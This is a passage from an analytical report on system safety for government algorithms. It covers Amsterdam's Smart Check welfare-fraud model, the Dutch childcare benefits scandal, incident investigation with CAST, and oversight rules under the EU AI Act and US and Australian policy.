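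Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients, did not. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) says the council gave valuable input, and the developers removed age and some other variables after its objections. But in March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to end, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

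Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each group that its model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the direction of the bias depended on this choice of measure. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, which is a bias against non-Dutch people. But the model was wrong about 33 per cent of the non-Dutch people it flagged and 40 per cent of the Dutch people it flagged, which is a bias against Dutch people.

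The data scientists reweighted the training data to correct the first bias. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
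|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model, in a test without consequences | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30 per cent; non-Western nationals, almost twice as likely | Men, by 14 per cent |
| Reweighted model, in the same kind of test | Almost no difference | A difference remained |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22 per cent |

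Lighthouse Reports found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that reweighting widened this gap as a side effect. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. A change procedure would have required the team to repeat the tests for every group that the change might affect, including those the change wasn't meant to help.

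### What the live pilot showed

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023. It hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a higher share of them. The journalists report that the model instead flagged more applications than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which ones to investigate.

The threshold was probably part of the reason. More than half of the past investigations used for training had been justified, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. In a hypothetical example, a model flags 80 per cent of faulty applications and 26 per cent of sound ones. About 75 per cent of its flags are right if half of all applications are faulty, but only about 19 per cent are right if 7 per cent are faulty. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the threshold wouldn't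 explain why the bias had changed direction.

Chance may explain some of it. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a relative difference of 22 per cent. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six. The city would have needed around 6,400 applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. Collecting that many at the pilot's pace would have taken a year or more. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

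Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports published its data and code. The sources also disagree about how the model was compared with the old method. In the Pulitzer Center story, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process. If so, the city could compare the model's results only with those from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

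In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Some of the team thought they could still fix the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, thought the idea itself was wrong because the city had not shown that its need for the algorithm justified the risk of automating unequal treatment.

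The decision was sound even if the bias results were partly noise. The pilot had not clearly shown that the model found more errors or spared more people an investigation, so applicants faced the risk with little to gain. Testing could have continued without consequences for them, as in the earlier trial.

### Retiring a system

A public body can stop one system without giving up algorithms. Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) had told the city's audit office a month before the pilot ended that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable. But a public body needs to know in advance what would make it stop a particular system. Otherwise it may not act until there is a scandal somewhere else. The Dutch immigration service stopped using a risk model in May 2021, according to a government reply to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The service had felt too little urgency to act on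 earlier advice about one of the model's indicators, which staff did not use in practice. Stricter privacy requirements, an internal technical review and the parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal helped prompt the decision to stop.

Amsterdam's condition for continuing was that discrimination be ruled out with certainty, but no test can do that, and the caseworkers' process would have failed the same condition. A more useful condition for retiring a system sets a number and a period. For example, an office could retire a model if it wrongly flags any group at least 25 per cent more often than the rest in two successive samples, each large enough to measure that difference. The office could also require retirement if, after a year, the model finds no more errors than random selection does.

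The fallback has to work on the day the model stops. An office that has dismissed its experienced caseworkers can't simply return to manual checks, so offices should have staff process some files without the model every month. They also have to examine the fallback for hazards. Amsterdam, for example, went back to a process that its own figures had shown to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

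The main safeguard in the manual process is that a second person checks every decision on an application, according to a draft letter to the council by Gemeente Amsterdam from around spring 2024. This can catch individual mistakes, but not a bias that both employees share. The draft also reports 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023. The city did not sort these complaints further, and since 2020 it had recorded only four with "discrimination" in the subject description. Those records can't show whether the manual fallback treats groups equally. After Rotterdam withdrew its model, it selected people at random instead.

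After a system is retired, records let others check what it did. Amsterdam was unusually open and gave journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' files, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. But the staff could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain. An office should therefore store each version of the model with its code, exact data split, threshold and test results, and have someone rerun the tests before the project team disperses. Personal data need restricted access and a deletion date that leaves time for appeals and investigations.

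The public record also needs updating. In September 2025 the Algorithm Register listed Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still included claims, made before the pilot, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff. A civil servant in another city who relied on the entry could conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a system that worked.

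Retiring a model doesn't undo the decisions it influenced. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office withdraws its model after the year of weaker review described earlier, when caseworkers accepted 263 recommendations and 83 households wrongly lost a payment. If the office waited for appeals, it would miss the households that never complained. One experienced caseworker who had not made the original decisions could re-examine all 263 files in about 16 working days, at 17 files a day.

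To find the 263 files, the office must have recorded which version of the model produced each flag. It then has to pay each household what it owes, compensate it for costs such as late rent charges, and explain the mistake. It also has to trace the data it passed on. If another agency has copied a note that a family was under investigation for fraud, the family may face new checks long after the office has switched the model off.

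## Reporting and investigating harm

The hypothetical benefits office can re-examine 263 files to find out which households wrongly lost a payment, but it has to investigate to learn why it took a year to notice. It also needs reports from its caseworkers and claimants, who are the first to see things go wrong, so that it notices sooner next time.

### Getting people to report

Dobbe lists common reasons why people don't use a reporting system: it is hard to understand, nothing happens after a report, or they fear that someone will use the report against them or a colleague. The benefits office could let caseworkers report a problem in two lines from the case software, and let claimants report one by phone without having to know that a model exists. It could tell everyone within two weeks what it found and changed, and it should keep reports out of staff appraisals and fraud files.

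The Dutch tax authority gave people good reason to stay silent. From 2013 until early 2020, it recorded suspicions of fraud in a database called FSV. Its benefits directorate, which pays income-related benefits for rent, healthcare, childcare and raising children, entered 9,084 people between 2014 and 2019. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), commissioned by the authority, covers these people. PwC sampled 450 files and found that the directorate also used the database to record citizens' questions, objections and reports of identity theft. It estimates that about 400 people who were entered after sending such a message or asking for a payment plan waited more than a year for a final decision on their benefits. About 2,300 people sent in evidence, and about 500 never got a reply.

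Organisations can also fail to act on warnings from staff. In 2017 a legal specialist gave the directorate's management a formal memo about one of its fraud investigations. MPs later complained that almost nobody had seen the memo for two and a half years, and the government said it deeply regretted that nobody had followed it up adequately.

Reports should include near misses, such as a wrongful stop to benefit payments that a caseworker cancels in time. An office can't investigate every report, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to investigate. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), guidance for the energy industry, advises operators to set clear priorities and share what they learn. A benefits office could investigate every wrongful stop that left a household unable to pay its rent, and any type of near miss that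 staff report five times in three months. The law may also require the office to report some serious incidents to a regulator.

### How CAST works

CAST is the investigation method based on STAMP. The chapter on it in *Engineering a Safer World* moves from the events to the people and organisations that should have prevented them. In outline, investigators take five steps:

1. Gather the facts. They put the events in order and identify the hazard and the safety constraint that did not hold.
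2. Model the control structure as it was at the time, including any feedback that never arrived.
3. Ask why each controller's actions made sense at the time. They record its responsibilities, its unsafe actions, what it believed and the circumstances it worked in.
4. Look for flaws across the whole structure, such as poor coordination or a gradual drift towards higher risk.
5. Recommend changes.

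The third step guards against hindsight bias, which makes a mistake look obvious once the outcome is known. The slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* tell investigators to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. Listing what people should have done doesn't explain why they did something else.

The slides use as an example a 2006 airliner crash in Lexington, Kentucky, which Paul Nelson, a pilot at the same airline, analysed with CAST. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but in the dark the crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for it, instead of runway 22.

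| Controller | Unsafe action | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Took off from the wrong runway | Their chart showed an outdated taxi route, the two runways looked alike from there, and they were short of sleep |
| Air traffic controller | Cleared the take-off without checking where the aircraft was | He was tired and doing two jobs alone, and from the tower the ends of the runways seemed to overlap |
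| Airline | Left the notice about the changed route out of the crew's papers | It trusted the airport's recorded broadcast to include the notice |
| Airport | Changed the taxi route with minimal signs | It had passed its last three inspections and believed that compliance meant safety |
| Air traffic management | Required two controllers, but only verbally, and did not check | It thought the instruction was clear and that working alone was rare |

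If the investigation had examined only the crew's actions, the airline might have retrained its pilots, but the next crew would have received the same outdated chart.

Investigators can also use CAST when there was no crash. In a 2025 MIT master's thesis, Braden Brower applied it to a long overhaul of the USS George Washington, because such overhauls raise sailors' risk of suicide and substance abuse.

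### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2005, the Netherlands introduced a childcare benefits scheme run by the tax authority. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how parents who had made small mistakes, such as leaving a signature off a childcare contract, had to repay large sums at once. Officials labelled them fraudsters and refused to say which information was wrong or missing. The authority told one mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, to repay 125,000 euros. Van Nispen (2024) quotes her in *Speech Michiel van Nispen*, which he gave as chair of a parliamentary inquiry.

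According to Dobbe, more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused. Many had to sell their homes or cars, and the consequences included divorces and suicides.

The official findings came in stages. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority had used a risk classification system in these cases. That December, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the cabinet resigned the following month. In a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government recalled that the cabinet had called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government. Van Nispen's committee then examined fraud policy from 1992 to 2021. In its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), it criticised the executive, the legislature and the courts. The government took nine months to issue its substantive response, Tweede Kamer's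 *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024).

### Three mechanisms

Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), applied STPA to the tax authority's core processes during the scandal. They worked from outside and after the event, although STPA is designed for use beforehand. Their two-page paper describes three mechanisms, each an example of a problem safety engineers already knew, but contains no control diagram or list of unsafe actions.

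The first is a lack of coordination. Several divisions could enter and update signals in the fraud database, but they followed different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had registered, changed or acted on a signal. According to PwC's report, the benefits directorate registered a signal only after judging it worth investigating, whereas the divisions for private individuals and small businesses registered signals first and assessed them later. If they found nothing worth investigating, they closed the entry but left it visible. An entry could mean that someone had found grounds to investigate, or only that a tip had come in. No instruction covered all the divisions, and the database kept no log of changes. In the early years, about 4,500 employees could read it.

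The second mechanism is a runaway feedback loop, in which a process amplifies its own effects. The directorate put 4,343 of the 9,084 people on a monitoring list, where they stayed for 4.8 years on average. Staff then had to manually check every application or change these people submitted. Some checks took more than a year, whereas the software normally processed changes almost immediately. About 400 people stayed on the list after the directorate found they were entitled to their benefits.

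Suppose a family on the list reports three changes a year and each manual check has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a fault. Over 4.8 years the family goes through about 14 checks, so the chance of at least one wrong finding is 51 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A family that isn't on the list avoids these checks.

Enbergs and colleagues add that until 2019 the authority also used data from the monitoring list to train and test its risk models. If so, earlier suspicion could influence whom the models selected next. This part of the loop is less well documented. PwC reports that, as far as it knew, data from the fraud database was not used in the risk model. The monitoring list was separate from that database, so the two statements could both be true.

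The third mechanism is a mismatch between mental models of a box marked "1x1" in the database. For the benefits directorate, a tick meant possible fraud that needed further assessment. Debt collectors read it as proven fraud and could refuse to base a payment plan on what the person could afford. The debt was then due in at most 24 monthly instalments, which for a debt of 125,000 euros would be about 5,200 euros a month. The directorate had ticked the box for 4,108 people. PwC estimates that about 1,000 of them were refused a payment plan or debt restructuring, but it could not fully establish that the tick was the reason.

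Investigators using CAST would ask why the collectors read the box this way, and the documents provide much of the answer. The collectors were supposed to ask the benefits directorate whether a person was to blame for the debt, but under work pressure they sometimes just looked up the box. Their misreading was also partly official policy. An earlier draft of the study, PwC's *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), notes that in 2014 their instructions made an entry in the database a reason to refuse debt restructuring, so as not to reward fraudsters. The government told the Tweede Kamer that such a rule should never have been in the instructions, and that no training in using the database had been available.

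Enbergs and colleagues do not formulate the missing constraints. The table suggests one for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Missing constraint | Who could have enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions used the database differently | No division may enter or change a signal except under shared definitions, and the database must log who did it and why | The tax authority's top management, since no division could give orders to the others |
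| The monitoring list prolonged suspicion | The directorate must remove people once it has found them entitled, and anyone else after a year unless an official gives new reasons in writing. Nobody may train a model on the list | The head of the benefits directorate, and the managers responsible for the risk models |
| Collectors misread "1x1" | Collectors must not refuse an affordable payment plan on grounds of fraud or gross negligence without a written, reasoned finding | The head of debt collection, with the benefits directorate supplying the findings |

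The last constraint would have required a large change in working habits. PwC estimates that in about 1,000 cases the directorate blamed people for their benefit debts without a written assessment on file.

### What the analysis adds and leaves out

Amnesty International's account centres on discrimination. The risk model gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores, which Amnesty considers racial profiling. Other accounts emphasise a harsh law that turned small errors into huge debts, and courts that failed to protect parents from it.

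The three mechanisms help explain why suspicion lasted so long and spread from one department to another. Removing nationality from the model would not have taken anyone off the monitoring list. A milder law would have reduced the debts, but collectors could still have treated a ticked box as proof of fraud. The findings also suggest fixes that managers could have made without waiting for parliament.

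PwC had already described the inconsistent use of the database, the monitoring list and the misread box without using STPA. Enbergs and colleagues' main contribution is to recognise these as familiar types of safety problem, which other agencies can look for in their own databases before anyone is harmed.

The paper leaves out nationality, the repayment rules, the courts and parliament. It also omits the requirement, described by Amnesty, that the authority recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them. A control structure could include all of these. For example, the repayment rules are control actions by parliament and the authority, and the recovery target is a goal that conflicts with the safety constraints. The omissions therefore result from where the researchers drew the boundary, and a full CAST analysis would have to extend it.

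The mechanisms also cover only part of the harm. PwC's percentages imply that about 6,100 of the 9,084 people were in the database because of childcare benefit. Even if each came from a different wrongly accused family, that would be less than a quarter of the 26,000 families. The other families must have been harmed in other ways, or through entries by other divisions.

For example, only a small percentage of the cases the risk model selected also had an entry in the fraud database. The government told the Tweede Kamer that between 2014 and 2019 the model sent more than 90,000 applications and changes to staff for manual checks, 28 per cent for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Staff lowered the benefit in over two thirds of the cases, but they were applying the same harsh rules that caused the scandal, so this doesn't show that the model worked well.

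### Blame and learning

Leveson calls blame the enemy of safety, and the conclusion in the MIT slides is that "blame is for the courts". Blame makes staff hide their mistakes, and it tends to fall on whoever was closest to the harm. If the tax authority had dismissed a debt collector for misreading "1x1", the instruction would have remained in force for the next collector.

A just culture is an attempt to make it safe to report mistakes without excusing everything. Dobbe summarises three steps proposed by Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot:

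1. Design a process for dealing with harmful events and risky acts. It should be separate from performance reviews, explain how it reaches its judgments and allow appeals.
2. Decide who takes part, so that the group is impartial and includes people who know the work.
3. Decide who chooses those people, so that managers don't impose the process from above.

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office stops a payment because she misread a code. A safety officer from another department and two caseworkers chosen by their colleagues could examine what happened. They might find that the manual gives the code two meanings, and have the manual changed. If they found that she had invented a document, they would refer the case for disciplinary action.

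### Redress and accountability

"The system failed" can sound like an excuse to a family that lost its home. Officials exercise public power, so citizens are entitled to know who decided what. A panel of colleagues may also be too forgiving. None of Dekker's three steps specifically includes the people harmed.

Dobbe replies that system safety has helped organisations define individual responsibility better, though people sometimes misread it as a way to shift responsibility from people to the system. This reply has some merit because CAST examines managers and regulators as well as front-line staff, so it can hold more people to account than a search for one culprit. But describing a manager's unsafe decision imposes no consequence for it.

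A public body can keep safety investigations separate from decisions about blame. Safety investigators find out what happened and how to prevent it. Disciplinary bodies and prosecutors deal with deliberate wrongdoing, such as hiding a document from an inquiry, and gather their own evidence. Parliament judges ministers. This separation can make it harder for a family to win a case in court, because they may need evidence from the safety investigation. The public body can help by publishing the findings and giving each family its complete file, keeping confidential only what staff disclosed about their own mistakes.

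A safety investigation is still needed after leaders are held accountable. The cabinet's resignation did not determine what rules a new fraud database should follow. PwC advised the authority to close the gaps in its procedures before switching on a replacement database.

The state owes a family the same compensation whether a debt collector acted out of malice or followed a bad instruction, so redress shouldn't depend on finding someone to blame. It still requires a thorough investigation. Amnesty criticised the compensation scheme announced in January 2021 for offering a fixed amount without assessing individual cases, and for not providing effective redress for discrimination. To redress discrimination, the authority would have to establish which parents the model had selected partly because of their nationality.

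The principles of a just culture also apply to claimants. The tax authority treated parents' honest mistakes as fraud, did not explain its accusations and gave parents little chance to defend themselves. An office that promises its caseworkers a fair hearing after a mistake should give claimants the same, for example when a parent forgets to sign a form.

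## Assigning responsibility and organising oversight

A public body can assign most responsibilities for preventing harm in advance, instead of leaving an investigation to establish them afterwards. It has to decide who enforces each safety constraint, who can stop the system and what the supplier must provide. These arrangements are part of a control structure whose upper levels are laws and supervisors.

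### One owner for each constraint

Suppose the hypothetical benefits office requires a caseworker, a team leader and a finance officer to approve every decision to stop a payment. The model wrongly flags 196 claims. If each of the three independently catches 80 per cent of the wrongful stops, about two households lose a payment (196 × 0.2³). But each of them knows that two colleagues will also check. If all three become less careful and each catches only half, about 25 households lose a payment (196 × 0.5³), compared with about eight if only two careful people had checked (196 × 0.2²).

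*Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) quotes an official at a supervisory agency who warned that people who know others are also responsible tend to think "it will probably be all right". The office can reduce this problem by giving each person something different to check. The caseworker checks the evidence, the team leader checks that the household has had its full ten days to reply, and the finance officer checks that the stop applies to the right account.

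Each constraint also needs one owner, who answers for whether it holds. The owner doesn't have to do all the work but must meet the four conditions for control. Offices often choose someone close to the work or the technology who lacks the power to enforce the constraint.

| Constraint | Tempting owner | What that person lacks | Better owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments resume within two working days of proof | Caseworker | Power to clear a backlog or hire staff | Head of benefits |
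| Nobody stops a payment based only on an unverified register entry | Data scientist | Authority over caseworkers | Team leader |
| Each caseworker gets at most 17 flagged files a day | Team leader | Control over the number of flags and posts | Office manager |
| The model changes only with the office's consent | Supplier | A reason to hold back its own update | Contract manager |

It is also a problem when the people with authority over a system know too little about it. An interviewee in the Delfos study pointed out that ministers answer to parliament for their departments' data science, although none of them had an affinity for the subject at the time. The head of benefits doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics, but she does need a weekly list of households that have sent proof and are still waiting, and someone who can explain why the list is growing.

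### Who can stop the system

Caseworkers can reject individual recommendations and the duty manager can suspend all the flags, but only the executive who accepted the system's remaining risk should be able to restart them. Restarting requires more authority because doing so by mistake can cause families to lose their income, whereas a mistaken suspension means the office misses some errors.

The duty manager shouldn't be someone whose targets depend on the number of flags. The office also needs a deputy to cover holidays and a telephone number that staff know. It can test the arrangement twice a year by measuring the time from the first call until the last flag disappears from caseworkers' screens, and by checking that payments continue in the meantime.

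### What a contract has to secure

Several of the professionals Delfos and colleagues interviewed worried about private suppliers. Involving a supplier makes it harder to know who is accountable, and the supplier may misunderstand how the office will use its product. The office can address much of this by writing the contract around the four conditions for control.

| Condition | What the contract should give the office |
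|---|---|
| Goal | The supplier accepts the office's safety constraints as requirements, and its fee doesn't rise with the number of stopped payments |
| Action | The office can switch off the flags without penalty, keep the old version while it tests a new one, and set deadlines for repairs |
| Observation | The office receives logs, test results for each group of claimants and prompt notice of serious faults found by other customers |
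| Model | The supplier discloses the intended use, the data behind its tests and the known ways the model fails |

The fee is easy to overlook, but a supplier that earns 20 euros for every stopped payment has a financial reason to flag more households, whatever the safety requirements. The contract should also let auditors and the ombudsman examine the system, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary. These rights have to outlast the contract, because an investigation may begin after the office has changed suppliers.

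EU law will only partly help public bodies assign responsibility. The AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. A benefits office that buys a finished product is a deployer, which this requirement doesn't cover, so it has to negotiate its own terms.

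The office may also become a provider unintentionally, for example by buying a general document tool and using it to assess who qualifies for benefits, which is a high-risk use. The original provider would then normally have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An office should check for such a statement before it signs. It can also copy the list of the provider's duties into an ordinary purchase contract.

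In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the president, issued purchasing rules for them in memorandum M-25-22. OMB told agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and to use contracts to control how vendors use government data.

### What twelve Dutch professionals described

Delfos and colleagues interviewed twelve professionals at ten Dutch public organisations, asking broad questions about the risks of machine learning in government and ways to reduce them. Six were data scientists or managers at organisations that used machine learning, and six worked for agencies that supervised its use. None was an expert in system safety.

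The analysis had five steps:

1. The researchers drew up codes, or labels for passages of text, from the concepts of system safety. The codes fell into five groups: institutional factors, technical factors, mitigation strategies, the four control conditions, and accidents.
2. They applied these codes to the transcripts and added 18 for other interesting points, which brought the total to 41.
3. A second person coded the interviews. The researchers then went through everything again with 51 codes and marked 328 quotations.
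4. They merged rarely used codes and checked that the labels still fitted.
5. They grouped the codes into themes.

The themes were five kinds of risk factor.

| Risk factor | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Organisational complexity | A citizen suffered repeated wrong decisions because two organisations interpreted the same data differently |
| Underdeveloped safety culture | Staff fill in checklists and stop thinking about safety |
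| Lack of knowledge | Temporary consultants take their knowledge of a system with them when they leave |
| Poor data and algorithm quality | An organisation used a model despite very low accuracy scores |
| System complexity | One model's bad output becomes another model's input |

The interviews also help explain why organisations find it hard to be open about their mistakes. One data scientist described a mistake that drew a strong political reaction and still made transparent development difficult four years later. Another interviewee had seen organisations do everything they could to avoid having to comply with openness requirements.

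Delfos and colleagues then looked for ideas that are central to system safety but missing from the interviews. They identified four:

- **Explicit safety goals and constraints.** A passenger train must not move while a door is open. The interviewees offered no comparable rules for their own systems.
- **Systemic factors in design.** The interviewees knew that organisations and politics matter, but they treated biased data as something to fix inside the model. The researchers would rather address bias where the data originate.
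- **Control structures.** The interviewees wanted clear responsibilities, but paid little attention to which constraints each level of government imposes on the level below.
- **Drift.** The interviewees did not discuss the tendency of systems to move towards higher risk. Delfos and colleagues illustrate it with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes a congressional committee blamed on faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by managers and weak government oversight.

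A public body can turn these four into questions for its own staff before buying any new software. If a data scientist, a team leader and a director disagree about what their system must never do, the body has found a gap.

### Why the interviews can't test the theory

Delfos and colleagues examined whether systems theory describes machine learning in government well. They reasoned that statements contradicting or failing to support the theory would count against it. They found none and concluded that their observations support the theory.

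It is hard to think of an interview answer that could have counted against system safety, because the theory covers technology, people, organisations, law and politics. An interviewee who blamed bad data had named a technical factor, and one who blamed managers had named an institutional factor. When nobody mentioned an idea from the theory, the researchers treated this as a gap in the professionals' thinking rather than a sign that the idea was unimportant.

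The gaps in what the interviewees said are also less clear than the list suggests. One data scientist asked why they should criticise a system that had worked for years. An official at a supervisory agency feared that organisations would replace experienced staff with cheaper labour once a system seemed to work. Both described ways a system can drift, without using the term. The finding about systemic factors is also weak, because the interviewees raised non-technical risks throughout and the paper's conclusion omits it.

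The study still usefully illustrates how the theory's vocabulary can organise practitioners' concerns. The second coder made the labels less dependent on one person. The researchers acknowledge that their reasoning cannot show that systems theory is the best approach, and they recommend trying others. A stronger test would be to give the same transcripts to coders who didn't know the theory, or to compare how well rival theories predict which systems later cause harm.

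### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act constrains the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which include AI that helps public authorities decide who receives essential benefits.

The rules for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, as does data protection law.

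Once the rules start, the provider will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, design it so that people can oversee and stop it, monitor how it performs, and report serious incidents. The deployer's duties, set out in European Commission's *Article 26*, are closer to daily work. A benefits office will have to:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
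- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the supervisor if it may present a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them;
- refuse to use a system that is missing from the EU's database.

Public bodies must also assess how an AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and update the assessment when things change, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The assessment covers how the body intends to use the system, who it will affect, how people will oversee it and what the body will do if a risk materialises.

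These duties fit system safety well in some respects. The Act requires overseers to have authority as well as training, and it provides for feedback from the deployer to the provider. But the provider's risk management covers only risks that it can reduce through the system's design or through technical information, so it does not cover a target of 40 files a day. The office monitors the system using the provider's instructions, and the provider may not know about that target. The rights assessment is therefore the main place where the office would have to address the target.

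Under the amending regulation, public bodies may refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them in this one, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. This will save work, but it could produce the box-ticking that the Dutch interviewees complained about. A public body can guard against that by including its own hazards and constraints in its answers.

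Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since the hypothetical office took a year to notice that its caseworkers were reviewing flags less carefully. The Act sets six months as a minimum and requires a period that suits the system's purpose. A benefits office should therefore keep its logs at least until the time for appeals and investigations has passed, subject to data protection law.

### Old systems and indirect access

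If a public authority's system is in service before 2 December 2027, the provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the system's design changes significantly after December 2027, the rules apply at once.

Applying the full set of rules to an older system as soon as it is redesigned, but otherwise later, gives public bodies a reason not to redesign it. Suppose two offices start using the same model in November 2027 and both discover in 2028 that it over-flags older claimants. One office has the model redesigned and must follow the full rules immediately. The other leaves it unchanged and has two more years to comply. A better rule would have set the same deadline for both, or allowed extra time for changes that only remove a hazard. Until the full rules apply, a public body can carry out the rights assessment voluntarily.

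The amending regulation also changes how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality watchdogs, obtain the documents they need for their work on high-risk systems. They now have to ask the AI supervisor, which gets the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary, though they can still ask directly where other laws let them. The extra step adds delay, and it doesn't work if the supervisor isn't yet functioning.

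Some public systems may fall outside the Act. Avola, the Dutch welfare tool described earlier, applies rules that people wrote, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes such rules. But the amending regulation includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in its list of AI types, so the boundary is unclear. Wrongly losing benefits harms a resident just as much if the software doesn't count as AI, and a system safety analysis would cover the software either way.

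### The American and Australian rules

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets requirements for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to important government services. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency has to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply.

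The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, for example if following it would seriously obstruct critical work. The agency reports waivers to OMB and publishes a summary. But the chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which conflicts with deciding when a safeguard may be dropped. An agency could reduce this conflict by requiring the official who handles appeals to sign each waiver as well.

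The memorandum applies only to federal agencies. States run much of the American welfare system, including decisions about food assistance and Medicaid, so it does not cover many caseworkers who use AI.

Australia's technical standard for government AI comes closest to the language of system safety. Statement 11, "Design safety systemically", requires agencies to analyse harms and build in ways to prevent, detect and interrupt them. The measures it lists include redundancy, fault monitoring, warnings, automatic recovery to a safe state, transfer of control and manual override.

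However, the list covers little beyond the technical system. It omits workloads, targets, appeals and who may use the override. It requires agencies to analyse harms using functional safety standards, which engineers apply mainly to make sure that protective functions work when equipment fails, but a benefits model can harm people even when nothing has failed. An agency could also meet the wording of *Statement 11* with an override button that no caseworker has time to use, so it should combine the list with an analysis of the people and organisations around the system.

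The table compares the three sets of rules. The Australian column covers *Statement 11* only.

| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | Australia's *Statement 11* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets constraints? | EU lawmakers set general duties, and the provider writes instructions for use | OMB sets minimum practices, and each agency applies them | The standard sets design criteria, and each agency analyses the harms |
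| Who can observe? | The deployer, the provider and the supervisor; rights bodies through the supervisor | The agency and OMB; the public through lists of AI uses and summaries of waivers | The agency, through fault monitoring and logs |
| Who can act? | Staff can override the system, the deployer must suspend a risky one, and the supervisor can intervene | The agency must stop non-compliant use; its chief AI officer can grant waivers | Operators, through manual override; the system, through automatic recovery |
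| What happens after a change? | A significant design change ends an old system's extra time, and the deployer updates its rights assessment | The agency's monitoring has to pick up changes in the system and its context | It sets no trigger for a new analysis, but agencies should be able to calibrate the system at deployment |
| When does it apply? | From December 2027 for most high-risk public uses, with extra time for older systems | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply | It sets no date |

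None of the three specifies the losses that a particular office must prevent. That is reasonable for rules that cover everything from border control to school admissions, but an office can comply with all of them without deciding that it must not withhold a payment after a household proves its entitlement.

### A supervisor that could observe but barely act

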